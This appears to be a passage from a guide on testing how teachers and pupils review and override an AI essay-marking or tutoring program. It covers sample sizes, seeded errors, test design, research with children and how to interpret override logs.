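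The formula doesn't work if a reviewer overrides none or all of the recommendations of one kind, because *z* is then infinite. Testers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of recommendations. For instance, if a reviewer overrides none of 40 correct grades, the override rate is calculated as 0.5/41, or 1.2%.

### How many people to test

Testing five people is a good way to find common problems. If a third of users misread a label, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will do so. But five successes prove very little. To see how little, find the largest misreading rate, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of nobody in a group of *n* misreading the screen:

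(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| People tested, with no misreading | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits assume that the people tested are a random sample of the eventual users. Volunteers who like technology may all understand a screen that confuses many of their colleagues. If one of the 30 people tested misreads the screen, the upper limit rises from 10% to about 15%, and if two do, it rises to nearly 20%.

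A provider can therefore start with five users, fix what confuses them, repeat this a few times and then test the finished screen on a larger group. It shouldn't count the early users in the final results, because they saw earlier versions of the screen.

### A test plan for essay marking

Suppose a school district plans to adopt a marking program that it believes is right about 95% of the time. Its teachers will enter a provisional grade before they see the program's. The district could test the program and its reviewers together as follows:

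1. It picks 30 teachers at random from those who will use the program, including new ones, and pays them for their time. Nobody who helped to choose the program takes part.
2. It collects 120 essays from earlier years, with permission and without names. Two experts grade each essay without seeing the program's grade, and a third settles disagreements.
3. Each teacher marks 30 essays a week for four weeks, in the hours when they normally mark and with a normal deadline.
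4. Each teacher sees six wrong grades among the 120, which matches the program's expected error rate. Three are too harsh and three too generous, because the teachers in the Greek experiment handled the two differently.
5. Different teachers see wrong grades on different essays, so that an unusually difficult essay does not distort the result.
6. Ten other teachers mark the same essays without the program. If they misgrade an essay too, the program may not be to blame.

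The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, such as undervaluing humour or ignoring a second page. If the district changes a grade, it must also change the explanation and confidence figure to match. Otherwise, a teacher will notice that the program praised an essay it failed, which is much easier than noticing that a consistent, well-written explanation is wrong.

The district should write down its pass criteria before the test, when nobody is yet tempted to adjust them. For example:

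- teachers correct at least 60% of the wrong grades, and the plausible range does not extend below 50%
- teachers spoil no more than 2% of the right grades, and the plausible range does not extend above 2.5%
- no teacher misreads the program's confidence figure

The first two limits, 50% and 2.5%, are linked. When 95% of grades are right, the review improves accuracy only if the share of wrong grades corrected is more than 19 times the share of right grades changed. The limits meet this condition because 50% is 20 times 2.5%. A changed grade should count as a correction only if it matches the experts' grade.

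Thirty teachers who each see six wrong grades have 180 chances to catch an error. If they caught 60% and every decision were independent, the plausible range would be about 53% to 67%. The real range would be wider, because one careless teacher might miss all six. The test could not settle whether teachers become less careful over the four weeks, because each week would include only about 45 wrong grades in total.

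After the last essay, the teachers answer the comprehension questions. In the debriefing that follows, the tester first asks each teacher which grades seemed wrong, then uses the log of what the teacher opened to go through the errors they missed. One teacher may never have reached the second page, while another may have read it, disagreed with the program and accepted its grade anyway. The first may need more time, and the second may need more confidence to overrule the program. The tester then reveals every planted error, and the district promises not to use the results to judge anyone's performance.

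If the program fails the test, the district should change the screen, the training or the workload and repeat it with new teachers, since the first group now knows what to look for. At five minutes an essay, the marking alone takes 400 hours, including the comparison group. That is too much for one school, but a provider selling to hundreds of schools could manage it, or several districts could share the work.

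### Tests that put users on guard

People who know they are taking part in a test look for tricks, so they will probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary use. A program that fails in the test will probably do worse in practice.

The most important choice in designing the test is how often the AI will be wrong. Schemmer's AI was right on 86% of hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that it was wrong on half of them. This gives plenty of data on how people handle bad advice, but it may also make them unusually alert. A test with a realistic error rate needs many more cases or many more people to collect as much of this data.

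The timing of mistakes also matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always put the unusual apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it fail. This order let them measure how people handle a first obvious mistake without the influence of earlier ones. In a school, mistakes can come at any time, so the marking test should spread them out and compare how teachers respond to the first wrong grade they see and to later ones.

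Questions can also reveal the purpose of the test. If a tester asks "What would make this grade wrong?" halfway through, teachers will start looking for wrong grades. Comprehension questions should therefore come after the marking, or go to different teachers. The district should tell participants at the start that the program makes mistakes, as the law and honesty would require in real use, and that the test may include some, but not how many or where.

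Short tests avoid boredom, but boredom is one of the things a school needs to measure. Goulas and colleagues plan a trial that would show teachers right and wrong AI grades. It takes about nine minutes, so it could not test whether teachers still check carefully after three weeks.

### Testing with children

Asking pupils whether they understand adaptive software's advice is an unreliable test. Children often try to please adults, and young children tend to choose the happiest face on a rating scale, so many will say yes to "Do you understand what the bar means?" even if they don't.

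Giving the child something to do works better. A tester might show an invented pupil, Sam, whose progress bar for fractions has just dropped after a typing mistake, and ask what Sam should do next. A child who says "Sam has forgotten fractions" has misunderstood the bar. One who says "try another one" may understand it well without being able to explain it. The child could also teach a younger pupil, or a puppet, how to use the screen. The tester should read the text aloud to half the children. If they do much better than the others, the words on the screen are too hard.

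Testers should take more care with seeded errors when the users are children rather than teachers. A wrong hint in a mathematics program could teach a pupil something false, and even adults in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making an AI's errors after it was turned off. The tester can plant the error in Sam's work instead and ask the child to check whether the computer helped Sam properly. Afterwards, the tester should explain the mistake and make sure the child knows the right method.

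Parents must give permission, and the child should be able to refuse or stop without giving a reason. The tester should say at the start that the program is being tested, not the child, and no result should go to the class teacher. A nine-year-old and a fifteen-year-old will read the same screen differently, so a provider needs enough children in each age group, and thirty pupils across ten school years is only three per year.

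### What override logs can and cannot show

Once the program is in use, the school can easily count how often teachers override it. Without knowing which grades were right, it can't tell what the number means. Suppose teachers override 40 of 1,000 grades:

| What happened | Correct grades before review | Correct grades after review |
|---|---|---|
| The program made 40 errors and teachers fixed them all | 960 | 1,000 |
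| The program made 200 errors and teachers fixed 40 of them | 800 | 840 |
| The program made no errors and teachers spoiled 40 grades | 1,000 | 960 |

The log is identical in all three cases. A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% after an update, the program may have improved, or the teachers may have stopped reading its recommendations. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, notes that judging whether people rely on software appropriately requires knowing how accurate both the people and the software are.

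Logs are still useful for deciding what to investigate, such as grades that a teacher confirmed too quickly to have read the essays. If nobody at a school has overridden a grade all year, the teachers are probably too busy or don't know how, although the program may be excellent. If overrides are common for one group of students, either the program or the teachers may be treating that group unfairly.

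To interpret the override rate, the school can have experts regrade a sample of essays without seeing the program's or the teacher's grades. The sample must include accepted grades to reveal errors the teachers missed. Suppose the experts regrade all 40 overridden essays and a random 100 of the 960 accepted ones. They find that 30 overrides fixed an error, 10 replaced a correct grade with a wrong one, and five of the 100 accepted grades were wrong. At that rate, about 48 of the 960 accepted grades were wrong, so the program made about 78 errors in total. The teachers corrected 30 of those errors (38%) and changed 10 of about 922 correct grades (1.1%) to wrong ones. Their review raised accuracy from about 92% to 94%.

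That estimate is imprecise because five errors in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The teachers might have caught as few as 22% of the errors or as many as 66%. Regrading 400 accepted essays instead of 100 would roughly halve the uncertainty about the error rate and take 25 more hours, at five minutes an essay. The school could spread this over a year and start again whenever an update changes how the program grades.
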